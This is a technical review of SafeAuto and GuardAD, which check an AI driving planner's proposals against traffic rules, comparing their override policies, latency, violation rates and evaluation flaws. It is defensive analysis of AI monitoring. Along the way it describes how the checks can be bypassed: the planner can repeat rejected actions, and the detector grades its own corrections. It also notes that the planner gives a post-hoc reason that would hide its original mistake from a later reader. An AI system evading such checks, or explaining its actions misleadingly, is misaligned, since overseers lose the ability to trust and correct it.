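The certified changes are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.4 on the 32 × 32 colour images of road signs allows every value to change by about 0.007, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. A sticker that covers a tenth of the image and changes the values there by 0.5 is a change of almost 9, compared with the certified 0.4. This kind of certificate does not cover such a sticker, or a truck parked in front of the light.

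*COLEP* (2024) uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. COLEP adds logical rules to this method and proves how often the set will still contain the correct answer when an attacker changes the image by up to a given amount. It also replaces the Markov logic network with probabilistic circuits, a type of model that allows exact and efficient calculation. For an unclear traffic light, the set might contain both red and yellow. A driving check could then run once for each colour and approve a proposal only if it passes every time.

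## What the system does when it disagrees with the planner

When the network's most probable action contradicts the planner's proposal, SafeAuto prompts the planner again instead of sending the network's action to the car. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because the network outputs a predicate such as Stop(x), while later questions to the planner about reasons and control values refer back to a sentence about the action. If the planner writes the new sentence itself, the conversation can continue as usual.

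### Asking again on each dataset

On BDD-X, the software turns the network's result into a suggestion, such as "The ego vehicle should stop", and adds it to the original question. The ego vehicle is the car that the planner controls. The suggestion doesn't include a reason, such as the rule the planner broke or the light the detector found.

On DriveLM, the network's most probable action may not match any of the multiple-choice options. The software therefore uses the network's probabilities to filter the options, and the planner chooses from those that remain. Options that share a predicate, such as "driving fast" and "driving very fast", are kept or removed together. Zhang and colleagues don't say below what probability the software removes an option, or what happens if every option falls below it.

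The paper also doesn't define when two answers conflict, which matters on BDD-X because an answer can contain several actions. Suppose the planner writes that the car is slowing down and then stopping, and the network's result is Stop alone. Under a strict comparison, this would count as a conflict, and the system would needlessly ask the planner again. Ties make a strict comparison riskier. When the planner proposes accelerating on an open road, the tie with (Accelerate, TurnLeft) could lead the software to suggest a left turn that the planner never proposed. A safer comparison would accept the proposal whenever it is among the highest-scoring entries.

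### A corrected case

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the override with a planner that proposes accelerating at a red light. The detector identifies the light, and the network assigns a probability of 0.02 to accelerating and 0.88 to stopping. The software adds the suggestion to stop, and the planner's output changes to the car slowing to a stop. When asked for a reason, the planner outputs that the light is red. It then predicts a speed of 2.51 metres per second (about 9 km/h) and a course of zero.

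In the example, the formula that favours the planner's proposal to accelerate has a weight of 8.77, and the red-light rule has a weight of 10.02. The difference of 1.25 makes holding the current speed about 3.5 times as probable as accelerating, if no other formula distinguishes the two.

The probability of 0.88 for stopping is harder to explain. The formulas that apply here don't distinguish Stop from Decelerate, so neither action alone could have a probability above 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of all the listed combinations that include Stop gives about two-thirds at most. The example also marks MLLMKeep(x) as true, although the planner mentioned only accelerating. It seems best to treat the numbers as an illustration of the procedure rather than output from the published network.

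The planner's explanation also needs caution, because the planner changed its answer in response to the software's suggestion to stop and only afterwards gave the red light as its reason. Anyone who later read only the final answers would conclude that the planner had detected the light and responded correctly. A car that used this method would also need to log the first proposal and the suggestion, so that the planner's mistakes would appear in the record.

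### The planner has the last word

On BDD-X, the network only makes suggestions, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a layer that can override unsafe proposals. The planner can repeat its first answer or choose another illegal action, and the paper doesn't describe a second check of the new answer. On this dataset, 4.50% of the final answers still broke one of the encoded rules. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these answers had passed the check and how many came after the planner failed to follow a suggestion.

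DriveLM's version is stricter because the planner cannot pick an option that the filter has removed. It still relies on the filter, and the planner may pick the worst of the remaining options.

Because the planner makes the decision, it can look at the images again and keep its correct proposal if the detector reports a red light that isn't there. This is an advantage only if the planner tends to resist wrong suggestions and accept right ones. A simple test would be to give the planner deliberately wrong suggestions in scenes where its first answer was correct and count how often it accepts them. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

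A second check would take little computation. The network only has to add up the weights again, although on BDD-X the software would also need GPT-4o to translate the new sentence into predicates. The loop would need a limit, because a planner that repeats its proposal would get the same scores and be rejected every time. After one or two failed attempts, the software could impose a cautious action. A rejected action would then never reach the controls, provided the control values follow the imposed action.

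### Three override policies compared

*GuardAD* also prompts the planner again, but its message includes the reason and the permitted actions, such as "Red light detected. Only actions that stop or decelerate are allowed." GPT-4o writes the message from a fixed template. Like Zhang and colleagues' paper, *GuardAD* describes no second check of the new answer.

The paper compares this policy with two alternatives. One forces a cautious action, such as stopping, whenever the planner breaks a rule. The other removes the forbidden actions and takes the planner's highest-scoring remaining action without querying the planner again. All three use GuardAD's own rules, so the results are evidence about override policies but do not measure SafeAuto itself. The planner was DriveLM, a driving model that shares its name with the dataset, and the scenes came from VRU-Accident, a benchmark of accident cases.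 Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen-3, judged how many answers would have led to an accident and graded task performance.

| Policy | Accident rate (GPT-4o) | Accident rate (Qwen-3) | Task score (GPT-4o) | Task score (Qwen-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.13% | 81.28% | 42.42 | 17.99 |
| Ask again | 35.61% | 32.80% | 52.21 | 42.36 |
| Force a cautious action | 28.74% | 30.17% | 38.16 | 14.56 |
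| Remove forbidden actions | 40.26% | 46.52% | 51.24 | 38.16 |

Forcing a cautious action leads to the fewest accidents but the lowest task scores, below even those of the planner without a safeguard. Stopping avoids many collisions, but often the car should instead slow down, steer or give way and then continue. *GuardAD* concludes that the policy is too conservative to be practical.

The policy's measured safety benefit depends on which model judges the results. Compared with asking again, the policy lowers the accident rate by 6.9 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, but by only 2.6 with Qwen-3. It also lowers the task score substantially, by 14 and 28 points respectively. There is no obvious way to weigh task score against accident rate, and a regulator might accept a much slower car in exchange for fewer collisions. But the benchmark consists of accident scenes, where a safeguard's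 alarms are more likely to be justified. In ordinary traffic, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false, and under this policy the car would stop unnecessarily for each one, possibly with another car close behind.

Removing forbidden actions preserves most of the task score but prevents fewer accidents than asking the planner again, probably because the planner's second choice resembles its first. If the software removes Accelerate, a planner that ranked it first may well rank Keep second, and the car continues towards the hazard at the same speed. Unlike removing an action, asking again makes the planner reassess the scene, at least in principle. It also tells the planner what the hazard is. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects, because no variant asks again without giving the reason.

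SafeAuto's procedure on DriveLM falls between two of the policies in the table because it both removes options and asks the planner to choose again. Its procedure on BDD-X is closer to GuardAD's, but the message is less informative. The wording of the message seems to matter. In *GuardAD*, overall results were worse when Qwen-3, LLaVA or Gemini wrote the message instead of GPT-4o, with the planner and the rules unchanged.

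None of the policies comes close to preventing all the accidents. GPT-4o judged that more than a quarter of the cases would end in an accident even with forced caution. The safeguard acts only when it detects a violation, so a dangerous proposal that breaks none of its rules goes through under every policy.

### How long the check takes

Zhang and colleagues do not report SafeAuto's running time. *GuardAD* measured it with two other planners, DriveLM and Dolphins, on a server with eight data-centre graphics processors. The distances below are for a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second).

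| Planner | Time without a check | Time with SafeAuto | Added time | Distance without a check | Distance with SafeAuto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 1.36 s | 1.79 s | 0.43 s | 19 m | 25 m |
| Dolphins | 2.75 s | 3.49 s | 0.74 s | 38 m | 48 m |

With the check, the car travels 6 metres further before it starts braking with one planner and 10 metres further with the other. Most of the delay comes from the planner itself. Even without the check, a planner that needs 2.75 seconds per decision is too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead.

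These times are averages, and they understate the delay in the cases that matter most, when the planner has proposed something illegal. The planner answers a second time only if the check rejects its first proposal. If the second answer takes as long as the first, a corrected decision takes at least 2.7 seconds with DriveLM, during which the car covers 38 metres. With Dolphins it takes at least 5.5 seconds and the car covers 76 metres. The averages are lower because most proposals pass; under the same assumption, the added time implies that at most about a third of the cases needed a second answer, even in these accident scenes.

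A delay also makes the facts out of date. A light that was green when the camera recorded it may be red by the time the planner has answered, and the check would have approved the proposal based on the old image. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o to translate sentences and recent motion, so their system also depends on a connection to remote servers, which a car can lose. Software that runs in the car would remove that dependency.

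Much of the extra delay is avoidable. The network's calculation takes almost no time, so the software rejects a proposal well before the planner finishes its second answer. While it waits, the software could ease off the accelerator or brake gently, then follow the new answer if that passes the check. A false red light would then cause a brief slowdown instead of a full stop. Neither paper tests this combination.

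### Does the corrected word change the motion?

A correction is useful only if it changes what the car does. The planner predicts speed and course from text that includes the suggestion and its new answer. Zhang and colleagues say the predicted values are highly correlated with the planner's answers about the action, but they support this only with examples and don't measure the correlation.

Their test results on BDD-X show almost no difference. All the figures below are for the planner with the improved training loss and retrieval.

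| Measure on BDD-X | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed error | 0.65 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| Speeds within 0.5 m/s of the recorded value | 88.79% | 88.84% |
| Course error | 3.85° | 3.85° |
| Courses within 1° of the recorded value | 94.07% | 94.11% |

Each of the two small improvements amounts to about one test case out of 2,123. On DriveLM, where the planner predicts a path over the next three seconds, the predicted path is on average 0.84 metres from the recorded one, with or without the check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the check has a minimal effect on these values and credit the training loss with most of the improvement over the basic planner.

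One explanation is that the check corrects too few answers to affect an average. It raised the share of correct actions on BDD-X by 1.18 percentage points, a net gain of about 25 cases. Even a large change in 25 speeds could have little effect on an average over 2,123.

The effect of retrieval suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Adding retrieval raised the share of correct actions from 61.94% to 91.00%, a net gain of more than 600 cases. But the speed error rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65 metres per second, and the course error fell only from 3.89 to 3.85 degrees. If the control values depended strongly on the planner's predicted action, correcting hundreds of actions should have had a clearer effect on these errors.

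A car's speed in the next frame depends mostly on its speed in the last one, and the planner's prompt includes the last seven speeds. In Zhang and colleagues' overview of SafeAuto, the planner first predicts that the car is moving forward, the check rejects this, and the planner changes its prediction to slowing to a stop. It then predicts a speed of 2.69 metres per second. Continuing the trend from the two previous speeds, 2.87 and 2.78, also gives 2.69, so the correction may not have affected the predicted speed.

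This example also shows why the test is weak. The speeds and accelerations imply that the frames are only about a tenth of a second apart. Braking can't change the speed much in that time, so even a planner that responded perfectly to the correction would predict nearly the same value. DriveLM's three-second paths give the car more time to respond, but its scenes contain so few violations that the effect would not be visible in an average.

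A direct test would use only the cases that the check corrected. The planner would predict control values for each case twice, once following its original answer and once following the corrected one, ideally for several seconds ahead. If the speeds after "the car accelerates" and "the car slows to a stop" are nearly the same, the check has corrected the description but not changed the driving. Zhang and colleagues don't report the corrected cases separately.

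The best available evidence that such corrections can change a car's motion comes from tests of *GuardAD* in a simulator where the planner's answers do control the car. *GuardAD* raised the share of successful routes from 8.46% to 12.32%. On one route, the planner made a wrong right turn that led to a collision when it drove without the safeguard, and avoided both with it. *GuardAD* uses different rules and a different planner from SafeAuto, so the result does not show that SafeAuto's control values would follow its corrected answers.

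Until someone tests this, the software could at least check whether the planner's predicted speed matches its stated action. If the planner answers that the car is slowing down but predicts a speed above the current one, a single comparison would detect the contradiction. SafeAuto has no such step, so an answer of "stop" can pass the traffic-rule check while the predicted speed keeps the car moving.

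## What SafeAuto's tests show

SafeAuto scores well above earlier systems on both datasets, but the check accounts for little of the improvement. On DriveLM, SafeAuto chose the recorded speed and direction in 74.60% of test cases, 13 percentage points more than DriveLM-Agent, the best earlier system in the comparison. The check contributed 0.59 of those points. One of the main measures on BDD-X is CIDEr, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a human description. SafeAuto scored 337.4 with the check and 334.8 without it, while the best earlier system, RAGDriver, scored 260.8.

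In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeAuto's three parts together significantly improve driving safety. Judging how much of any improvement comes from the traffic-rule check requires comparing results with and without it while keeping the rest of the system the same.

### Accuracy with and without the check

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on each dataset with and without retrieval. An action counts as correct if it matches what the recorded driver did.

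| Version of the planner | BDD-X | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 61.75% | 60.58% |
| Improved training loss | 61.94% | 63.21% |
| Improved loss and check | 62.97% | 66.86% |
| Improved loss and retrieval | 91.00% | 74.01% |
| Improved loss, retrieval and check | 92.18% | 74.60% |

On BDD-X's 2,123 test cases, the check adds 22 correct actions without retrieval and 25 with it. On DriveLM's 685, it adds 25 without retrieval but only 4 with it. Retrieval seems to fix most of the DriveLM errors that the check would otherwise correct.

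These are net figures. A gain of 25 could mean that the check corrected 25 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 100 and spoiled 75. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the check rejected a proposal, which would narrow the possibilities.

### Violations with and without the check

The violation rates show more directly whether the check serves its purpose. The numbers of cases in this table are based on the assumption that every test conversation counts once.

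| Version of the planner | BDD-X | Cases | DriveLM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 11.64% | 247 | 1.03% | 7 |
| Improved training loss | 8.44% | 179 | 1.46% | 10 |
| Improved loss and retrieval | 5.90% | 125 | 1.03% | 7 |
| Improved loss, retrieval and check | 4.50% | 96 | 0.75% | 5 |

On BDD-X, the check removes about 30 of the 125 violations that remain before it is added, or just under a quarter. The violation rate falls by 7.14 percentage points from the basic planner to the complete system, and 80% of that drop (5.74 points) occurs before the check is added. On DriveLM, the check removes about two violations.

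The check's share of the reduction in violations depends partly on the order in which the parts were added. Zhang and colleagues added the check after the other two parts, which had already removed about half of the violations on BDD-X. The check might remove more violations from a planner that breaks more rules, but they give no violation rate for a planner with the check and no retrieval.

The training loss had an odd effect. It is meant to improve numerical predictions, yet on BDD-X it removed about 68 violations while adding only four correct actions. On DriveLM, it added about three violations. Retraining a language model changes many of its answers, so some of this may be chance variation between training runs. The check's effect is easier to interpret because the check doesn't require retraining, so the planner is presumably the same with and without it.

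The two tables also suggest that much of the check's accuracy gain on DriveLM does not come from correcting rule violations. Without retrieval, the planner broke a rule in about 10 cases, so correcting violations could have added at most 10 correct answers, but the check added 25. The other 15 or more probably come from the formulas about recent motion, which help predict how fast the recorded car went next. The scores for speed and steering fit this explanation, since the check added 24 correct speeds but only 7 correct steering choices.

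Zhang and colleagues write that the check corrected many dangerous actions, but a net reduction of about 30 in 2,123 cases is modest, and they don't break it down by rule. Some of the planner's proposals may have been to accelerate at a red light, while others may only have left out slowing down at a merging-traffic sign.

### How the violations were probably counted

The paper reports the violation rates without defining a violation or stating the denominator. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code include commands for scoring actions and control values on BDD-X, but none for counting violations.

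The denominator for these rates does not seem to be simply the number of test conversations. On BDD-X, 95 violations would be 4.47% and 96 would be 4.52%, so no whole number of cases gives 4.50%. None of the other three BDD-X rates matches a whole number of cases either, and on DriveLM only the 1.46% rate does. Zhang and colleagues may have left out some cases, counted individual actions instead of conversations, or averaged several runs. The case counts above are therefore approximate, but the percentages can still be compared with one another.

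It is also unclear which formulas are counted. The recent-motion formulas probably aren't, at least on DriveLM. Without the planner's proposal, the network chooses a speed based on little except recent motion, and it was right in only 49.49% of cases. A planner that broke the recent-motion formulas in only 1% of cases would be right only slightly more often, but SafeAuto's planner chose the right speed in 65% to 80% of cases.

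Zhang and colleagues don't mention any human labels for the lights and signs in the test scenes, so software most likely applied the traffic-rule formulas to the detector's facts and the planner's final answer. If so, they used the same detector and rules both to correct the planner and to grade it.

For example, suppose a planner commits 100 real violations, and the detector finds the relevant light or sign in 60 of them. The detector also reports a light or sign that isn't there in 20 cases where the planner's proposal was lawful, so the measured number of violations is 80. If the check removes all 80, the measured rate falls to zero, but 40 real violations remain and the check has changed 20 lawful proposals. A detector that never found any lights or signs would produce a measured violation rate of 0% even without the check.

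The retrieval figures have the same problem because retrieval also relies on the detector's facts. If the detector misses a red light, neither the planner's examples nor the violation count will reflect it.

The accuracy figures can partly test whether the corrections were right, because the recorded drivers did not rely on the detector. On BDD-X with retrieval, the check removed about 30 violations and added 25 correct actions. If most of its corrections had responded to lights that weren't there, accuracy would probably have fallen. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 25 correct actions may not have come from the same cases as the removed violations.

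Zhang and colleagues could also apply the same count to the recorded drivers' own actions, which would give a useful human baseline. If the drivers were counted as breaking the formulas in 4% of the BDD-X clips, because of false detections, overly strict formulas or real offences, the planner's rate of 4.50% would be close to human driving by this measure. If the drivers' rate were 0.5%, the planner would still be doing much worse than people.

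### Why violations remain after the check

If the count of violations relies on the detector, missed lights and signs cannot explain the ones that remain, because running a red light that the detector missed would not be counted. In every remaining violation, the check would have had both the fact and the rule it needed.

On BDD-X, there are then three ways for a violation to remain:

- The network approves the proposal because the planner formula outweighs the traffic rule. This is possible at a stop sign with the weights in Zhang and colleagues' diagram.
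- The network rejects the proposal, but the planner repeats it despite the suggestion.
- The planner changes its answer to another action that breaks a rule.

The remedy depends on which of these is most common, and the published results don't separate them. Larger weights on the traffic rules would help with the first, and a second check of the new answer would help with the other two.

On DriveLM, the planner cannot choose an option that the software has removed, so the roughly five remaining violations must have passed the filter. A soft rule lowers an option's probability, but not necessarily below the threshold. Other formulas can also raise that probability. For example, if a car has recently been driving fast and the light is red, the recent-motion formula raises the probability of driving fast, even though the red-light formula forbids it.

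If Zhang and colleagues did use independent labels, missed lights and signs could account for many of the remaining violations, and the 4.50% rate would be a better guide to real driving.

### The predicates help more through retrieval

The detector's facts and the predicates for recent motion improve the planner's accuracy far more when used for retrieval than when used for the traffic-rule check. For each scene, the retrieval component combines the video, the recent control values and the environmental predicates into one list of numbers. Training adjusts this combination so that scenes with similar human descriptions get similar lists. The planner is then given the past drives whose lists are closest to the current scene's as examples.

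Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval on BDD-X with and without the predicates, using one or two examples per scene. The basic planner, which has no retrieval, was right in 61.75% of cases.

| Information used for retrieval | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Video and control values | 59.06% | 59.91% |
| Video, control values and predicates | 91.47% | 91.00% |

Without the predicates, the retrieved examples made the planner slightly less accurate. With two examples, adding the predicates produced about 660 more correct actions, compared with 25 from the check. Retrieval also removed more violations than the check, about 54 compared with 30, but SafeAuto reports no violation rate for retrieval without predicates.

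Zhang and colleagues suggest that the predicates help because they are less noisy than raw video and control values. This is plausible, particularly for recent motion, because the retrieval component already receives 28 control values from the past seven frames, and a predicate such as HCSDecelerate mostly restates them. A gain of 31 percentage points is still surprisingly large for true-or-false facts that receive only half the weight of the video or the control values. Repeating the test without the motion predicates, and then without the light and sign predicates, could show which of them matter.

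A developer with a good detector might therefore improve the planner more by using the facts to choose its examples than by using them to check its answers. But good examples only make an unlawful answer less likely, so rejecting one still requires a check.

The planner chose 10 more correct actions with one example than with two. Using two improved its explanations, though, and Zhang and colleagues used two in the final system. This minor setting changed accuracy almost half as much as the check did.

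### Chance, recorded scenes and the choice of planner

Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. The DriveLM differences with retrieval are too small to rule out chance. For 5 violations in 685 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 1.7%, which includes every DriveLM rate in the table. The accuracy gain of four cases could also be due to chance. Even if the check corrected four answers and made none wrong, that would happen one time in 16 if each change were equally likely to help or harm.

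The BDD-X results are stronger. Both versions of the system answered questions about the same clips, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers the check changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If it changed fewer than about 160 this way, the net gain of 25 correct answers is unlikely to be chance. The number is probably lower than 160, but only Zhang and colleagues can confirm it.

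Agreement with a human driver is also a limited measure of safety. The planner's answer counts as wrong if it slows down early for a junction where the driver held a steady speed, and as right if it proposes running a red light that the driver ran. On BDD-X, GPT-4o also has to reduce each description to one of 16 actions, even though the check works with combinations of actions. When a car slows down and then stops, the score may depend on which action GPT-4o picks.

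Because the scenes are recordings, the planner's answers don't affect what happens next. On a real road, braking too late at one moment makes the next decision harder. A correction that comes too late to stop the car before the line would still count as a success in these tests.

The tests are also limited by their planner, Video-LLaVA, which uses Vicuna 1.5, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. A newer planner may break fewer of the encoded rules, leaving the check less to correct, or it may make mistakes that the formulas don't cover. Zhang and colleagues describe SafeAuto as "plug-and-play", meaning that it can be added to any planner of this type, but they tested it with only one. The later GuardAD tests include SafeAuto with other planners.

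### Inconsistencies in the tables and the code

In their February 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues report SafeAuto's speed accuracy on DriveLM as 81.61% in the main results but 79.85% in the comparison of its components. The lower figure is probably correct. It appears again in the predicate tests, while 81.61% is also DriveLM-Agent's steering score in the row directly above, which suggests a copying error. If so, SafeAuto's gain in speed accuracy over DriveLM-Agent is 14.45 percentage points instead of 16.21.

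The predicate tests contain two more errors. The DriveLM speed and steering scores also appear under BDD-X. SafeAuto gives the average for the complete set of DriveLM predicates as 78.12, but the three scores in that row average 78.78. This mistake makes the complete set look worse than the reduced ones. None of these errors affects the action accuracies or violation rates above, but they are a reason to be cautious about differences of less than a percentage point.

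The published code would allow only a partial check of the results. In its instructions, Zhang and colleagues list the DriveLM version of the safety check and the DriveLM scoring program as still to be added. They also give two BDD-X formulas in shorter form than in the paper. The red-light formula leaves out the ban on yielding, and the stop-sign formula leaves out the ban on pulling over. These may be simplified examples, but if the software uses them, its violation rates could differ from those calculated with the paper's formulas.

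It is also unclear which scenes Zhang and colleagues used to train the network. The only BDD-X command for extracting predicates points to the folder of test data, and the next command trains the network. The extraction command may only be an example, since the test scenes need predicates too. Even if they did train the network on test scenes, the effect on accuracy would probably be small, because its 35 weights on BDD-X are too few to memorise 2,123 cases. But the check's gain is only 25 cases, so even a small effect could account for part of it.

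## How the check is extended to moving road users and time

Suppose a car is driving towards a junction where its light is green. A cyclist is coming from the side street on the right at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) and isn't slowing down. SafeAuto has no predicate for the cyclist, so if the planner proposes keeping the same speed, that decision passes the check in every frame until the car and cyclist collide.

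A predicate such as CyclistOnRight(x) records where a cyclist is, but not whether the cyclist is moving. Suppose one cyclist is waiting at the kerb, four metres from the car's lane, and another, also four metres away, is about to ride in front of the car. The predicate is true of both, so a rule that stopped the car for the moving cyclist would also stop it for every cyclist waiting there. To tell the two apart from their positions, the check has to compare several frames.

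### Adding time to the network

GuardAD's predicates describe the position and motion of each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, alongside facts about the car itself and the traffic rules. These facts form a state that changes from one step to the next. A Markov logic network uses the recent states to infer hazards that no single observation would reveal. Rules link the hazards to constraints, such as a ban on accelerating. If the planner's proposal breaks a constraint, the software asks the planner again, as described earlier.

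In an nth-order Markov model, the present state depends on the previous n states. For a Markov logic network, the general form is:

P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, …, Sₜ₋ₙ) = exp(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / Z

Sₜ is the state at step t, and c₁ is the number of true groundings of formula 1 in the window from step t−n to step t. GuardAD uses n = 4. The calculation is the same as before, except that time steps now count as objects and Z sums over all possible current states. A formula about a cyclist at a step has one grounding for each cyclist at each step, and all these groundings share one weight.

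The word "order" has a different meaning in "first-order logic", where it concerns variables that stand for objects. *GuardAD* calls SafeAuto's check first-order and compares it with GuardAD's own version for n = 1, but the two are not equivalent. With n = 1, GuardAD's network links each state to the one before, whereas SafeAuto's network does not link states, and its only facts about the past concern the car's own motion.

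### The cyclist in a four-step window

The following example uses invented formulas and weights. WillCross(c) means that cyclist c is about to enter the car's lane. Cameras can't detect this directly, so the network infers it from Closer(c, s), which is true if the cyclist moved closer to the lane at step s.

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closer(c, s) ⟹ WillCross(c) | 1 |
| ¬WillCross(c) | 2 |

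The upper formula has four groundings for each cyclist, one per step. The lower one reflects that most cyclists near a road don't ride out in front of a car.

If WillCross(c) is true, all four groundings of the upper formula are true and the lower formula is false, so the score is 4. If WillCross(c) is false, the lower formula adds 2, but the upper formula loses a point for every step at which the cyclist came closer. With m such steps, the score is 6 − m. The probability that the cyclist will cross is therefore:

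P(WillCross) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − 2))

The table shows two cyclists at half-second intervals. The car detects both at the same distance. One keeps riding, while the other stops four metres from the lane.

| Time | Distance, keeps riding | Probability | Distance, stops | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10 m | 0.12 | 10 m | 0.12 |
| 0.5 s | 8 m | 0.27 | 8 m | 0.27 |
| 1.0 s | 6 m | 0.50 | 6 m | 0.50 |
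| 1.5 s | 4 m | 0.73 | 4 m | 0.73 |
| 2.0 s | 2 m | 0.88 | 4 m | 0.73 |
| 2.5 s | 0 m | 0.88 | 4 m | 0.50 |

Suppose a probability above 0.7 activates a constraint that allows only slowing down or stopping. For the cyclist who keeps riding, the constraint applies from 1.5 seconds, one second before the cyclist reaches the lane. For the cyclist who stops, it also applies at 1.5 and 2.0 seconds and then lapses, so the car brakes briefly and unnecessarily. For a cyclist who had been standing at the kerb all along, the probability would stay at 0.12 and the constraint would never apply.

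With n = 1 and the same weights, the probability could never exceed 0.27. A larger weight would raise this limit, but then a single wrong measurement of the cyclist's position could make the car brake. A longer window is less sensitive to such errors but delays the car's reaction. The best length also depends on the time between steps, since four steps cover two seconds here but only 0.4 seconds at ten frames per second.

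Even a warning one second ahead may come too late for a slow planner. With the DriveLM planner, a decision under GuardAD took 1.77 seconds on average, and this cyclist would be in the lane by then.

The software also has to recognise the same cyclist in successive frames. If a parked van briefly hides the cyclist and the software then treats the cyclist as a new road user, the count of steps restarts at zero. *GuardAD* lists tracking among the parts that need improvement.

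Hidden facts such as WillCross(c) can make the calculation harder. With one such fact for each of 30 road users, there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. If every formula concerns only one road user, as in the example, the network separates into 30 small problems with two worlds each. Formulas about how road users affect one another, such as a car braking for a pedestrian, would join some of these problems.

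The weights matter as much here as they do in SafeAuto. If the upper formula in the example had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the probability would never exceed 0.5 and the constraint would never apply. *GuardAD* tests the effect of changing the predicates, the override policy, the model that writes the message and the lengths of two time windows, but not the weights. Its results therefore don't show how much the measured safety depends on the weights, and its stated limitations don't mention them.

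### The test on accident videos

The main test of GuardAD uses *VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025), a benchmark about vulnerable road users, meaning people who travel without a vehicle's protection. It contains 1,000 dashcam videos of real accidents and near-accidents, 730 involving pedestrians and 270 involving cyclists. Each video comes with six multiple-choice questions, covering the weather and light, the surroundings, the road layout, and the accident's type, cause and prevention.

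None of these questions asks what the car should do next. The accident rate, which also served to compare the override policies, is therefore *GuardAD*'s own measure and rests on the verdicts of GPT-4o and Qwen-3. The main test covered three planners:

| Planner | Judge | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 64.13% | 56.14% | 35.61% |
| DriveLM | Qwen-3 | 81.28% | 61.89% | 32.80% |
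| Dolphins | GPT-4o | 89.33% | 67.17% | 32.50% |
| Dolphins | Qwen-3 | 92.35% | 75.55% | 41.44% |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT-4o | 53.92% | 50.01% | 43.05% |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen-3 | 56.33% | 52.78% | 49.09% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, GuardAD lowers the accident rate by an average of 32.07 percentage points across the three planners, and SafeAuto lowers it by 11.35. Dolphins accounts for more than half of GuardAD's total reduction, while the rate for EM-VLM4AD falls by only 10.87 points. Two other safeguards in the comparison, both designed for robots, lower the average rate by about 3 and 2 points.

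The benefits were much smaller in ordinary driving scenes from the DriveLM dataset. GuardAD raised the average task score by about 3 points with either judge, compared with about 2 for SafeAuto. The results for these scenes include no accident rate or count of false alarms, so they don't show how often GuardAD would interrupt a planner that was driving well.

### Which failures each safeguard prevents

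*GuardAD* sorts the DriveLM planner's failures into four categories. Any answer that broke a traffic rule counts as a rule violation. Sudden-movement failures began when another road user appeared or changed course abruptly. An ego decision error is an unsafe choice by the planner that involved neither a broken rule nor a sudden movement. The fourth category includes wrong facts, ambiguous instructions and answers that the software translated into the wrong action.

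| Type of failure | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | 1,395 | 617 | 369 |
| Sudden movement of another road user | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 |
| Ego decision error | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 |
| Other | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 |
| Total | 6,413 | 5,614 | 3,560 |

The unprotected planner's total is exactly 64.13% of 10,000, and the other two totals also fit 10,000 cases to within one case. The benchmark has only 1,000 videos, so each planner probably answered ten times per video. Repeated answers about the same accident are not independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 10,000 separate accidents.

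SafeAuto prevents a net 799 failures, and rule violations fall by nearly as many, 778. This is expected, since the check's traffic rules cover only lights, signs and lane lines. Ego decision errors rise slightly, from 1,302 to 1,363, possibly because rule violations take priority when failures are sorted. If SafeAuto corrects an illegal answer but the new answer would still cause a crash, the case moves into another category.

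GuardAD cuts failures from sudden movements by about two-thirds, which supports using predicates about other road users. However, this explains only part of its lead over SafeAuto, because it has 727 fewer failures from sudden movements but also 771 fewer in the "other" category, which includes ambiguous instructions and mistranslated answers. Rules about moving road users seem unlikely to correct those problems, so something else probably contributes, perhaps the more informative message to the planner.

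A test with fewer predicates also suggests this. It again used the DriveLM planner on the accident videos:

| Predicates available to GuardAD | Accident rate (GPT-4o) | Accident rate (Qwen-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Car and traffic rules only | 48.32% | 53.62% |
| Other road users only | 53.47% | 57.84% |
| All | 35.61% | 32.80% |

With GPT-4o as the planner, GuardAD has an accident rate 7.8 points lower than SafeAuto's even without any facts about other road users, when the two use roughly the same kind of information. Adding those facts lowers the rate by another 12.7 points, so they account for about three-fifths of GuardAD's lead over SafeAuto with this planner.

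The contribution of time is less clear. *GuardAD* reports the best results with n = 4, but its version with n = 1 still outperformed SafeAuto. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including other road users, and a smaller part from tracking what they did over several steps.

### How far to trust the comparison

The accident rate depends heavily on which model is the judge. For the unprotected DriveLM planner, the rates from GPT-4o and Qwen-3 differ by 17 points, twice the improvement from SafeAuto when GPT-4o is the judge. Because the videos are recorded, a judge has to estimate what would have happened if the car had followed the planner's answer. Comparing a sample of the verdicts with those of human experts would show which judge, if either, is more accurate.

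GPT-4o also both writes GuardAD's messages to the planner and judges the planner's new answers, so it might favour answers that follow its own instructions. Qwen-3 doesn't write the messages in the main test, and GuardAD still has the lowest accident rate for every planner when Qwen-3 is the judge, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A more serious concern is that GuardAD's developers tuned its settings on the same videos that they used for the main results. Using the DriveLM planner, they tried several window lengths, several lengths of the planner's own observation history and several models for writing the message, and kept the ones that worked best. This probably makes the results somewhat better than they would be on new videos. It also gives GuardAD an advantage over SafeAuto unless SafeAuto's settings were tuned the same way.

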